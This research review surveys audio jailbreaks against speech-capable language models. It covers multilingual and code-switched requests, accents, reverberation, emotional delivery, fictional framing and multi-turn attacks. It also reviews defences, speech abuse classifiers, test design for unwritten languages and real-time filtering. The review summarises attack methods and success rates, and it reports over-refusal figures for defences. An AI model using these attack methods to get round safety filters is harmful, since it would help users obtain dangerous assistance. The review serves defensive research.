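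SALMONN's opposite trend probably reflects poor comprehension rather than better safety. It refused 62% of harmless requests in a single language and solved only 2% of spoken maths problems. A model that handles speech this poorly can't give many harmful answers, and it presumably handles requests that mix two languages even worse.

Across all nine models, the refusal rate fell from 81.5% for one language to 69.8% for two non-English ones. Of that 11.8-point drop, about 7.3 points became deflections and 4.5 points became harmful answers. The drop in refusals is more certain than this split. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge on only 77% of the answers they checked for a non-English pair, and most disagreements in the wider check were about whether an answer was harmful or off-topic. The judge and annotators almost never disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal or harmful.

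The models understood the mixed requests less well, but this doesn't explain why they gave more harmful answers. The share of matching harmless requests they answered fell from 70.9% when the requests were in one language to 55.7% when they mixed two non-English languages. If poor comprehension were the only change, harmful answers should have become rarer too. Voxtral also had the highest attack success rate even though it solved 73% of spoken maths problems across the five languages and was second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro at identifying the topic of a sentence.

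Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that the models' safety training is at fault. But a model could also understand enough of a request to answer it and still miss the word that makes it harmful. This may be true of Voxtral, whose transcription accuracy was 95% in English but only 49% in German and 52% in Italian. When the team added nonsense words to the requests in a further test, average attack success rose from 18.4% to as much as 24.6%. They suggest that models stop recognising the critical terms but still follow the rest of the request. That is a kind of partial comprehension, so the two explanations overlap.

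*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) compared written and spoken requests in six languages, using AdvBench, machine translation and synthetic voices. It tested five open models chosen because they rarely answered harmful requests in English. In German, the attack success rate was 3.9% for text and 12.3% for speech. The increases were smaller in Italian (4.1% to 6.5%) and Spanish (3.2% to 5.4%), and Portuguese hardly changed. English speech did slightly better than English text.

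Averaged over the five models, attacks succeed about 6.2% of the time in speech and 3.9% in text, a ratio of 1.6. The abstract gives a ratio of 3.1 for multilingual attacks, but that figure is for German alone.

When Peng and colleagues translated their requests into other languages, by contrast, average attack success fell. They attribute this to limited training in languages other than English. Their set includes older models, and some may have understood too little to give a harmful answer, as SALMONN apparently did with mixed languages. To separate safety from incomprehension, researchers need to report how many harmless requests the model answers in the same language.

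None of these studies covers an unwritten language. They all translate written requests into other written languages and use a synthesiser to read them aloud, which wouldn't work for a language with no spelling. The closest evidence is the result for two non-English languages, because speakers of small languages often mix in words from a larger one that isn't English, as a Hokkien speaker might with Mandarin. But all five languages in that test are European and have plenty of text, so the result is probably weak evidence of how well a model would refuse requests in Hokkien.

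### Accents, echoes and tone of voice

Ordinary accents seem to matter little on average. Peng and colleagues measured attack success rates of 22.1% for American and British voices, 23.8% for Australian voices, 24.5% for Indian voices and 21.5% for recordings of six real speakers. The rates varied more within individual models. With a British voice, the rate rose from 27% to 40% in Spirit LM but fell from 39% to 19% in SALMONN.

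Roh and colleagues found a larger effect with one kind of synthetic voice. The average rate was 11.4% when synthesisers built for languages such as Korean or Arabic read the English text, compared with 2.5% for synthesisers trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Singaporean English. The voices built for other languages may mispronounce English in ways that few real speakers do, so the higher figure is weak evidence about people with Korean or Arabic accents.

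Distorting the recording had a much bigger effect. With one kind of reverberation, the average success rate across the six languages rose from 6.2% to 33.6%. English rose from 2.0% to 17.6%, and German from 12.3% to 41.6%. The researchers count an answer as a success if Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, labels it unsafe, which doesn't show whether the answer would help the person asking.

Tone of voice may matter even when the recording is clear. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, used a synthesiser to read 95 harmful English requests in six different ways, without changing a word. They then counted how many harmful answers Qwen2-Audio gave:

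| Delivery | Harmful answers out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panicked | 38 |
| Angry | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
| Whispered | 28 |
| Harmful answer to at least one of the six | 44 |

GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to at least one of six deliveries for 15 requests, and to about 2% of requests in a neutral voice. The last row counts six attempts per request, so it isn't comparable with the neutral row. The rows for single deliveries are comparable with it, and even whispered requests succeeded seven times as often as neutral ones.

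It's unclear which property of the voice causes this. A panicked voice differs from a neutral one in pitch and speed, and the commanding version uses a different speaker. The model may mishear some words in emotional speech, although Qian and Li removed three requests because of transcript errors. Three people also recorded 20 of the requests, and 25 of their 60 panicked recordings got harmful answers. But the paper gives no neutral result for these speakers, so the effect of their tone is unknown.

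Wang and colleagues also included angry and frightened voices in their varied speech, and refusals barely fell. Those voices were only some of the varied clips, but the models were also newer than Qwen2-Audio. Developers should probably include emotional speech in their safety tests, but a tenfold increase in one older model may not occur in current ones.

Qian and Li also tried a filter that looks for both harmful text and an unusual delivery. In a pilot test, it cut attack success on Qwen2-Audio from 46% to 6% and wrongly refused about 3% of harmless emotional clips. Llama Guard 3, which is part of the filter, also helped judge whether the attacks succeeded, so the test wasn't fully independent.

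### Attacks that change the request

Refusals are much less reliable when someone tries to get around them. Wang and colleagues tested two groups of spoken jailbreaks, those contained in a single message and those that build up over several turns. The table gives the share of English requests that each model refused.

| Model | Plain request | Single-message attack | Attack over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
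| Kimi-Audio | 98.5% | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| MiMo-Audio | 94.3% | 45.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.2% | 44.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 97.0% | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.2% | 47.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 92.1% | 29.4% | 10.0% |

A high refusal rate on plain requests is a poor predictor of how a model will respond to attacks. GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini-3-Pro both refused more than 90% of plain requests but no more than 10% of requests spread over several turns.

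Models sometimes refuse attacks more often in speech than in text. Gemini-3-Flash refused 48% of single-message attacks in English speech, but only 17% of the written versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to write longer, more detailed answers to text, and give short refusals more often in speech.

Gemini-3-Flash also answered many attacks that it could classify as unsafe. When prompted to judge whether the written versions were unsafe, it labelled 78% of them correctly. This supports running a separate check, since the model can often identify a harmful request when that is its only task.

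Another attack plays a harmful spoken request beneath a harmless one. Only 5–15% of answers were unsafe, depending on the model and language. But in about half or more of those cases, the same model responded safely when given the hidden request alone. The exact shares are uncertain because each model gave only 27 to 77 unsafe answers.

### Comparing attacks and defences on the same models

Published attack success rates are hard to compare because researchers use different models, requests and judges. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of attack in a common test on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in synthetic speech.

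They also tested two defences. One is VoiceSHIELD-Small, the English classifier built on Whisper's encoder, which blocks a request before the model answers. The other is a written instruction that tells the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the rows except the last show attack success rates:

| Test | No defence | VoiceSHIELD-Small | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
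| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Fictional framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied voices and languages, any of 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Altered recordings, any of 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the five attacks | 28.0% | 19.0% | 7.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

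The paper's own averages are slightly lower (24.5%, 16.5% and 6.4%) because they include plain requests.

Fictional framing was the most successful attack that used a single try. The higher figure for varied voices and languages isn't directly comparable, because the attack counts as a success if any of 20 versions works. Repetition alone can raise a success rate a great deal. If every try had the 7.1% chance of a plain request and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

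1 − (1 − 0.071)²⁰ = 0.77

The measured rate is lower than 77%, probably because some requests nearly always fail and others succeed easily. The two attacks with 20 tries can be compared fairly. Varying the voice and language worked about twice as often as altering the recording, but Feng and colleagues varied voice and language together, so these averages can't separate the effect of language from that of accent or mood. All ten languages have a written form.

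The VoiceSHIELD-Small classifier stopped nearly all the text jailbreaks read aloud, which often tell the model to ignore its instructions, but it made little difference to harmful requests placed among harmless ones. This pattern fits its training on attacks against the voice system itself. The classifier also had little effect on the attack with varied voices and languages, which is unsurprising because it was trained only on English studio recordings.

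It also blocked far more harmless requests than in its developers' own test, raising the refusal rate by 13.6 points. Harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart here because they often share a subject.

The written instruction reduced attack success much more, but models given it refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Ceccatelli and colleagues found a similar result when they instructed models to restate the request in English and check its intent before answering. In GPT-4o, harmful answers fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from about 11% to 89%. In Voxtral, harmful answers fell from 48% to 22%, but answers to harmless requests also fell, from 83% to 22%.

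Attack success and over-refusal have to be reported together, as the results for individual models show. With no defence, MOSS-Audio-4B gave harmful answers to only 9% of the harmful requests framed as fiction, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests. Voxtral-Small refused 1% of harmless requests but answered 86% of the harmful requests framed as fiction. Qwen3-Omni answered none of the plain harmful requests but 45% of those framed as fiction.

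One defence, the written instruction, raised the success rate of an attack on Voxtral-Small from 39% to 50%. The attack places a harmful request among harmless ones.

### Persistent attackers

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can keep trying. Peng and colleagues tested eight attacks on their 12 models. The most successful one, which adapts the request over many rounds, had an average success rate of 96.2%. Persuasive rewording reached 90.4%, although a request counted as successful if any of 40 versions worked.

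The team also tested five defences. Three were written instructions, and two were text classifiers that checked the model's answer. The table gives attack success rates for the most effective defence of each type.

| Test | No defence | AdaShield (written instruction) | Llama Guard 3 (checks the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 21.5% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Persuasive rewording | 90.4% | 57.2% | 82.1% |
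| Adaptive attack | 96.2% | 75.9% | 81.0% |
| Average of plain requests and all eight attacks | 53.7% | 34.1% | 35.7% |

Checking the answer with Llama Guard nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests and had little effect on the models' accuracy in a spoken quiz. AdaShield was slightly better on average but lowered quiz accuracy by up to 6.3%. Neither stopped a persistent attacker, although attackers needed more attempts to succeed against Llama Guard.

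Llama Guard's good result on plain requests depends on having a written answer to check, which a model such as MOSS-Speech may not provide.

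## Do speech classifiers work in languages they were not built for?

None of the studies discussed here tests a sound-based filter on an unwritten language. The closest evidence comes from projects that search for inflammatory words and insults in recordings of African and Indian languages. All of these languages are written, but the systems use little or no text in those languages.

### Matching speech against spoken keywords

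A system can search speech for a word without knowing its spelling if it has a recording of the word. Acoustic word embeddings make this search fast. Each embedding is a fixed-length vector that represents a short stretch of speech, whatever its duration. Two people saying the same word should produce vectors that are close together.

In *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages*, Jacobs, Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023) applied an embedding model to Wolof and Swahili after training it only on other languages. They trained it on 300,000 pairs of recordings, each pair containing the same word twice, from transcribed speech in Abkhazian, Basque, Czech, Swedish and Tamil. An encoder turns one recording into 100 numbers, and a decoder has to reconstruct the other recording from them. Because the two recordings can differ in voice and speed, the numbers have to capture the sounds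 the recordings share.

To search for a keyword, the system averages the vectors of ten recorded examples, t₁ to t₁₀:

q = (f(t₁) + f(t₂) + … + f(t₁₀)) / 10

It doesn't know where words begin and end in a new recording, so it cuts the recording into overlapping windows of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. For each window s, it calculates a distance from the keyword:

d = 1 − cos(q, f(s))

A small distance means the window probably contains the keyword. Speakers of an unwritten language could supply the examples by saying each keyword ten times.

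The team compared this system with speech recognisers they had fine-tuned on different amounts of transcribed speech. They tested the systems first on clean recordings of people reading aloud, then on broadcasts from three Kenyan radio stations. In the broadcasts, they searched for 14 Swahili words that local experts considered inflammatory. A Swahili speaker checked 100 clips that each system had flagged to see whether they contained a keyword.

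| System | Swahili speech it used | Recall, read speech | F1, read speech | Radio clips with a keyword, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 30 hours | 98.6% | 98.0% | 52 |
| Recogniser | 1 hour | 76.1% | 85.1% | 42 |
| Recogniser | 5 minutes | 42.6% | 58.9% | 36 |
| Acoustic word embeddings | about 1 minute | 56.1% | 56.6% | 45 |

On read speech, five minutes of transcripts gave a slightly higher F1 than a minute of spoken examples. The gap was wider in Wolof, at 60% against 50%. But the embeddings from spoken examples found more of the keywords in both languages. That may matter more if a person reviews what the system flags.

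The radio results are much closer. Jacobs and colleagues describe the embedding system as comparable to the 30-hour recogniser, although it scored seven points lower. With 100 clips per system, that gap could easily be due to chance, and so could the embedding system's lead over the five-minute recogniser. The comparison also slightly favours the embedding system. The team checked its 100 best matches, but picked 100 at random from each recogniser because the recognisers gave no confidence scores. The broadcasts had no transcripts, so nobody knows how many keywords any of the systems missed.

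Still, the recognisers had more trouble than the embedding system with the change from read speech to radio. Of the clips that the 30-hour recogniser flagged, 30 contained music, compared with only two of those that the embedding system flagged.

Both systems also build on XLS-R, an encoder trained on unlabelled speech in 128 languages, including Swahili but not Wolof. The Wolof result is therefore the better guide to performance in languages absent from the encoder's training data, but it comes only from clean read speech.

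Finding word boundaries more accurately and training on related languages could both improve the embeddings. The team's Swahili-trained model reached an F1 of 93% when given the true word boundaries but 78% with sliding windows, so finding where words begin and end is a large part of the problem. Jacobs (2023), in *Multilingual Acoustic Word Embeddings For Zero-Resource Languages*, reports that a model trained on a related language beat one trained on ten times as much data from unrelated languages.

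### What a keyword list misses

The Swahili list includes the words for "war", "blood" and "cockroaches", but also "move", "states" and "riddle", all of which have harmless uses. Jacobs and colleagues give the English example "do not kill your neighbour", which contains a violent word but isn't hate speech. They intended their system to pass clips to human moderators, who aren't available during a conversation with a voice assistant.

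The list also has to contain every word the filter should catch. Acoustic word embeddings store how a word sounds, not what it means, so "pool" lies near "ball" but not near "ocean". Each synonym therefore needs its own recorded examples. In one collection of Hindi voice chats, researchers counted 1,059 different profane words. Speakers often mumble such words or leave them unfinished.

Jacobs also built embeddings that reflect meaning, without transcripts in the target language. The method groups similar-sounding stretches of speech into pseudo-words and learns which of them occur in similar contexts. Spoken versions of "football" and "soccer" should then get similar vectors. This could extend a short keyword list to related words, but the system would still judge words, not whole requests. To catch the question about the neighbour's door, it would have to block ordinary words such as "neighbour"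 or "door", which would also block many harmless questions.

### Detecting abuse in ten Indian languages

A classifier that processes the whole recording doesn't need a word list. *ADIMA* (Gupta, Sharon and colleagues, 2022) provides 11,775 clips for training and testing such classifiers, split about equally among ten languages: Bengali, Bhojpuri, Gujarati, Haryanvi, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia, Punjabi and Tamil. The clips average 20 seconds and come from conversations that users had reported as abusive in public voice chatrooms on ShareChat, an Indian social network. Three annotators per language marked a clip as abusive if it contained swearing or other abusive words, which 43% of the clips did.

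Classifiers trained on one of these languages often worked as well on another. The team measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless clips. A classifier trained on Tamil scored 83.4 on Punjabi, while one trained on Punjabi scored 82.0. A classifier trained on Hindi scored 79.1 on Kannada, while one trained on Kannada scored 75.4. Tamil and Punjabi belong to different language families and probably share few swear words, so the classifier must have relied on something other than those words. Gupta and colleagues suspected pitch, emotion and intensity.

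However, their encoder had been trained on unlabelled speech in Indian languages, which may have helped it with the test language. Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages*, instead used CLAP, an encoder whose training data, according to the paper, included none of the ten languages. CLAP was trained on recordings, many of them of everyday sounds, paired with English descriptions. It places a clip and a matching description close together in one vector space.

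They trained a small classifier on CLAP's vectors, using the labelled clips from all ten languages, and got an average macro-F1 of 76.6. In the five languages where the results are comparable, its scores were one to three points below Gupta and colleagues'. The classifier used the full training set of about 8,000 clips. The "few-shot" in the paper's title refers to an extra step that adjusted the vectors with up to 50 examples per class, which didn't help in seven of the ten languages.

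CLAP can also work without labelled clips. The developer writes two descriptions, such as "This audio contains abusive speech" and "This audio contains normal speech", and the system picks the one whose vector is closer to the clip's. Average macro-F1 ranged from 53.6 to 65.6 depending on the wording, compared with about 50 for random guessing. So this method does little for a developer who has no labelled recordings in any language.

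For an unwritten language, the important test is how well the classifier works without labelled examples in the target language. Sankaran and colleagues report 76.81 with the target language left out of training and 76.83 with it included. Such a small difference would be remarkable, but I would treat it with caution.

Without the few-shot step, the published scores for nine of the ten languages are identical to one decimal place whether or not the classifier was trained on the target language. Two classifiers with different training data are unlikely to get such similar scores, so some of the numbers may come from the same runs.

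*Abusive Speech Detection in Indic Languages Using Acoustic Features* (Spiesberger, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, using the same clips. Each classifier's score is the average of its recall on abusive clips and its recall on harmless ones, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers trained on nine languages and tested on the tenth averaged 0.77, while one trained on all ten scored 0.79. Leaving out the target language therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly, at least for this kind of abuse.

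### Meaning or tone of voice

Spiesberger and colleagues got these scores with a classifier that received no words, only 88 measurements summarising each clip, such as loudness, pitch and the length of voiced stretches. Loudness was among the most useful. If you pick one abusive and one harmless clip at random, the abusive one has the higher average loudness 82% of the time, so a classifier that measured only loudness would have an area under the curve of 0.82. Gupta and colleagues' best network reached 0.86 on Hindi.

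The researchers conclude that angry speech played a critical role, and they suggest that the classifiers may respond to excitement in general, since anger and happiness often look alike in these measurements. The recordings may offer an even simpler cue. The harmless clips have only about half as many voiced stretches per second as the abusive ones, so some harmless clips may contain long silences.

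*Multilingual and Multimodal Abuse Detection* (Sharon, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results for five of the languages. Accuracy was 79–81% with simple acoustic features and 79–82% with vectors from a pre-trained speech encoder. The team calls the simple features "emotion" features, although they describe the sound in general and may carry some information about words. The team also warns that the dataset may have a sampling bias and that an emotion-based classifier may miss subtler abuse.

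Anger may sound similar in Tamil and Punjabi, which would explain why the classifiers transfer so well. But a filter that relies on an angry tone would miss a calm request for dangerous help. MuTox's good zero-shot results may also depend on tone, because its labels cover abuse too.

Speech classifiers can learn from words when tone is no help. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*, An, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic voice to read out English posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or normal. They trained a speech classifier on 14,183 of these clips, about 26 hours of speech. It was 71% accurate both on new synthetic clips and on 300 posts that ten people read aloud in quiet rooms. A speech recogniser followed by a text classifier was 74–77% accurate. So the speech classifier must have learned something about the words, but only in English, the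 language of all its training data.

Another way to control for tone is to choose harmless clips that also contain suspicious words. *ToxicTone* did this more or less by accident when it kept only Mandarin clips whose transcripts a text classifier had scored as probably toxic. Human listeners judged just 32% of them toxic. On this harder set, a classifier based on an emotion encoder had an F1 of 48%, while flagging every clip would have scored 49%. The classifier's precision was 57%, compared with 32% for flagging every clip, so emotion did carry some information. A general speech encoder reached an F1 of 61%, and the best combination of sound, emotion and transcript reached 64%.

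*Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the game platform Roblox by kind of harm. The researchers trained a classifier on thousands of hours of real voice chat and scored it by average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds. A classifier that guesses at random would score roughly the category's share of the test set.

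| Category, English voice chat | Share of test audio | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 64% | 93.8% |
| Racism | 11% | 66.3% |
| Bullying | 15% | 37.2% |
| Dating and sexting | 12% | 35.4% |

Racism and sexting are about equally common in the test, but the classifier was far better at detecting racism. Liu and colleagues explain that racist speech, like profanity, depends more on particular keywords, while bullying and sexting depend more on the meaning of the sentence. A request for dangerous help is probably closer to bullying and sexting. Matching the speech vectors to vectors of the transcripts during training raised the score to 77.3% for racism, but only to 40.8% for bullying and 37.9% for sexting.

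The team's preliminary experiments also suggested that the classifier can work only in languages that both encoders have already trained on. The results from Indian chatrooms were much more encouraging. A classifier that detects angry swearing may transfer to a new language almost unchanged, but one that detects meaning probably needs an encoder that has learned the language. OMNIGUARD's multilingual results are for written prompts, so they don't settle the question for speech.

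Large audio language models may have the opposite weakness and depend on words even where tone should matter. In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with sarcasm in English and Mandarin. They made one version of each recording that evened out the pitch and loudness but left the words intact, and another that kept the pitch but blurred the words. For Qwen3-Omni, the area under the curve in Mandarin was 0.69 with the words intact and 0.55 with them blurred. In English, the figures were 0.67 and 0.37, although differences in clip length explained more than half of that gap. With the words blurred, the model never answered that a speaker was sarcastic. A filter built on such a model might handle calm requests well in languages it understands and fail in others.

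### Why most safety tests leave out unwritten languages

Most spoken safety tests, including AudioSafetyBench, start as written requests that researchers translate and have a synthetic voice read aloud. Tests of conversation and emotion also tend to start from a script. For *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote a turn in a dialogue transcript to make it unsafe and chose a new emotion for it. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) controls tone by having the same synthetic speaker say the same harmful instruction with different emotions, but this requires a synthesiser that can express emotions in the language being tested.

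The method is popular because it's cheap, nobody has to record themselves asking for help with a crime, and every model gets exactly the same requests. But it can't include an unwritten language, and recording people instead solves only part of the problem. Researchers often use a speech recogniser to discard unclear clips, as VoxSafeBench did with Whisper, and a text classifier or language model to judge the answers. For an unwritten language, human listeners would have to do both jobs.

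A written language with no synthesiser is easier to work with than an unwritten one, since people can read the translated requests aloud. Labelled data for such languages is also growing, but mostly as text. *AfriHate* (2025) adds 15 datasets of hateful and offensive language from across Africa, which has more than 2,000 languages, and lists the script for each language it covers.

Some methods for separating words from tone have the same limitation. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022) used a neutral synthetic voice to read transcripts of emotional recordings. If a model still recognised the emotion, it had to be using the words. This is a good test in English, but it can't be run in an unwritten language, which has no transcripts and no synthetic voice to read them.

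### A test for an unwritten language

A proper test would start with spoken requests from bilingual speakers, who could read or hear a short description of a situation and then ask for help in their own words. This avoids the stiff phrasing of translated sentences. Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject, such as asking how to get into one's own house without damaging the lock.

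To separate meaning from tone, the same person should record both requests twice, once calmly and once angrily. Suppose speakers record 100 such pairs, which makes 400 clips:

| | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless request | 100 | 100 |

A filter that only detects anger would flag the 200 angry clips. It would catch half of the harmful requests and block half of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. If the test had contained only angry harmful clips and calm harmless ones, the same filter would have had a perfect score. For dangerous requests, the most important figure is recall on the 100 calm harmful clips. With so few clips, a recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it would be better to use 400 pairs, which would halve the margin.

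Researchers could add altered recordings like those of Sun and colleagues, because changing the pitch or blurring the words needs no transcript. In a tonal language, flattening the pitch would change the words, so for Mandarin the team only halved the variation in pitch. The team used a speech recogniser to check that the words were still clear. In an unwritten language, listeners would have to make that check.

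Insults need a separate set of recordings and a separate score, because a good result on insults could hide a complete failure on harmful requests. Acted insults may differ from real ones. Gupta and colleagues found real insults through user reports, which work in any language, whereas the ToxicTone and MuTox teams chose many of their clips with text classifiers.

Labels should come from people who listen to the recording, without a written translation. At least three people should judge each clip, and researchers should report how often they agree. For ADIMA, agreement averaged 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement would probably be lower for requests, because listeners have to judge what someone could do with the answer, not just notice a swear word.

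Test speakers should not appear in the training data. ADIMA split its clips at random, and almost a quarter of the speakers had contributed more than one clip, so a classifier could have learned some of the voices.

The test language should be absent from the encoder's training data. This is hard to arrange because speech encoders now learn from unlabelled audio in more than 1,500 languages, and companies often don't publish what their voice models trained on. It would help to report results separately for languages absent from the training data and languages included only as unlabelled recordings. The second case is realistic for many unwritten languages, since people can record speech without writing it down. Researchers should also say whether the encoder trained on a close relative of the test language. A good result in Hokkien, which is related to Mandarin, might not carry over to a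 language with no widely spoken relatives.

### Where the recordings could come from

Community speech projects already have some of what such a test needs. *Voice of a Continent* (2025) describes several sources of African speech, such as short stories that The Brick House Cooperative published with narration in ten languages, including Edo, Ibibio and Tiv. It also lists over 1,500 hours of news broadcasts in 11 languages. Jacobs and colleagues took their Swahili recordings from Common Voice, a project in which volunteers read sentences aloud.

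These collections contain ordinary speech in written languages, without safety labels. Researchers could use them to test how often a filter flags harmless speech, but not whether it catches harmful speech. The people involved may be more useful than the recordings, because they know how to find speakers, get consent and pay contributors.

Projects that start by recording free speech are a better model for an unwritten language than projects that start by giving speakers a sentence to read. Contributors to the Thiomi collection can speak first and leave the transcription to others, and Meta's speakers answered questions in their own words. A safety project could collect free speech in the same way, using the situations described above, and skip the transcription.

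Skipping transcription would save a lot of work. The 11 ToxicTone annotators spent about 900 hours on 52,062 clips, with at least four people judging each one, so each judgement took roughly 16 seconds. At that speed, three listeners could label 400 short clips in a little over five hours of combined work. Linguists report that transcribing newly documented languages takes 50 hours per hour of audio. At that rate, transcribing the 400 clips could take more than 30 hours if they lasted six seconds each. Judging requests would be slower than spotting insults, but even at a minute per judgement, the labelling would take 20 hours.

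The recordings would be sensitive because they would contain real voices asking for help with crimes. An and colleagues warned their ten readers that the texts were hateful and got their consent to use the recordings only for research. In a small community, where listeners may recognise a voice, contributors would probably also want a say in who can download the recordings. One option is to keep the harmful recordings private and let developers submit their filters for testing, which would also keep the test out of future training data.

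## Can a filter act in time without refusing harmless speech?

A filter that scores well on finished recordings can still fail in a live conversation, because it has to decide while people are talking and can't take back sound that has already played.

The newest voice models leave less time for that decision. Full-duplex models, such as Moshi and GPT-Live-1, listen and speak at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. Suppose a user asks how to open a front door without a key, pauses, and then adds that it's the neighbour's door and the lock mustn't show any marks. A full-duplex model could already be giving advice about lost keys when the user adds the harmful part.

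Most models wait for the user to finish. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models on real English conversations and synthetic ones. The median model stayed silent in 94% of the cases where the user was still speaking or had only paused. But models rarely interrupt a user when they should. The four closed models did so in 0–9% of the cases that called for it, so a developer can't count on the model to cut off a harmful request.

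In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) found that the timing of the user's speech can also affect whether a full-duplex model refuses, and that the effect differs between models. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) includes a test of refusals over up to ten rounds of conversation, with an interruption in every round.

### What each option costs

The most cautious option is to check the whole request before the model answers. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that transcribing a request and filtering the text adds 250–320 milliseconds. GPT-4o took 320 milliseconds on average to reply in 2024, according to OpenAI, so the check would nearly double its response time. The delay would be less noticeable in the many voice services that take one to two seconds to reply, according to VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?*

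It's harder to know when the request is complete. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate turns, although GPT-Live doesn't. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who is speaking. The text of the latest message, and even its speaker, can change as more audio arrives. A filter may judge half a question if it checks the message before it is final, but waiting may make it act too late.

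Outside developers have less control. LiveKit, which makes software for voice apps, notes that GPT-Live starts and ends its own turns and that an app can't create or cancel a reply. To wait for a safety check, an app would have to hold back the audio.

Another option is to score a sliding window, for example the last two seconds of audio, every half second. This doesn't require waiting for the user to finish, but a window may contain "open without a key" or "my neighbour's" and not both. It also gives the filter more chances to be wrong. A six-second request contains nine such windows. If each had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the windows were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

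1 − (1 − 0.005)⁹ = 0.044

Overlapping windows share audio, so the real figure would be somewhere between 0.5% and 4.4%.

Streaming guards for text score everything so far, which avoids splitting a request. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) performed about as well as checks on complete responses after processing an average of 18% of the response. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial response are, so it can act before the harmful part appears. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels each token as the model produces it.

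All three work on text. In a 20-second spoken answer, 18% is 3.6 seconds, or about nine words at 150 words per minute. OpenAI's live checks are the closest equivalent for full-duplex speech, but OpenAI's system card gives no error rates for them.

A developer can also delay the reply slightly, so that the filter checks each stretch before the user hears it. *SentGuard* (2026) does this for text, using a short buffer and checking one sentence at a time. The delay is longer for speech, because a 15-word sentence lasts about six seconds. The user waits much less if the model produces audio faster than it plays. But a full-duplex model can generate only a little ahead, since its next words may depend on what the user is saying now. Uberti and Malkani kept buffering to a minimum to get replies in under a second, and a half-second buffer holds little more than one word.

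The last option is to let the model speak and stop it mid-sentence if the filter flags the reply. This adds no delay for harmless requests, but the user hears part of a harmful answer. OpenAI's default checks run every 100 characters of transcript, or roughly seven seconds of speech, so they depend on the transcript running well ahead of the audio. OpenAI also notes that a reply the user interrupts has no final transcript, so the last few words may go unchecked.

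Blocking a request to GPT-Live doesn't stop speech that is already under way, according to OpenAI's documentation, though a corrective instruction can interrupt it. An app can mute playback itself, but it also has to discard audio waiting to play. Pydantic, which makes software for building AI agents, warns that some services generate audio well ahead and keep sending it after the model stops. Waiting for the model to stop speaking is slower than muting playback. When users interrupted the models in *DuplexAct*, the average delay before silence ranged from about one second to five. For the closed models it was 1.6–2.4 seconds, enough for another four to six words.

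Whether those words matter depends on the kind of harm. An answer to the lock question probably starts with a few words of introduction, so stopping it after two seconds prevents nearly all the harm, but an insult can be over in half a second. I would therefore buffer the audio where abuse is the main concern, and stop the model mid-sentence when it gives dangerous instructions.

### How often a flag is right

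Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a small false alarm rate produces many wrong flags. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 spoken requests, of which 50 are harmful. A filter with 80% recall catches 40 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,950 harmless requests, it produces about 498 false alarms, and about 7% of its flags are correct.

| False alarm rate | Recall | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
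|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 40 | 50 | 44% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 25 | 50 | 33% |

The second row requires a better filter. If a developer instead raises the threshold on the same filter, it will also catch fewer harmful requests, as in the third row.

If errors are independent, someone who makes 40 harmless requests in a conversation has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% rate and an 18% chance at the 0.5% rate.

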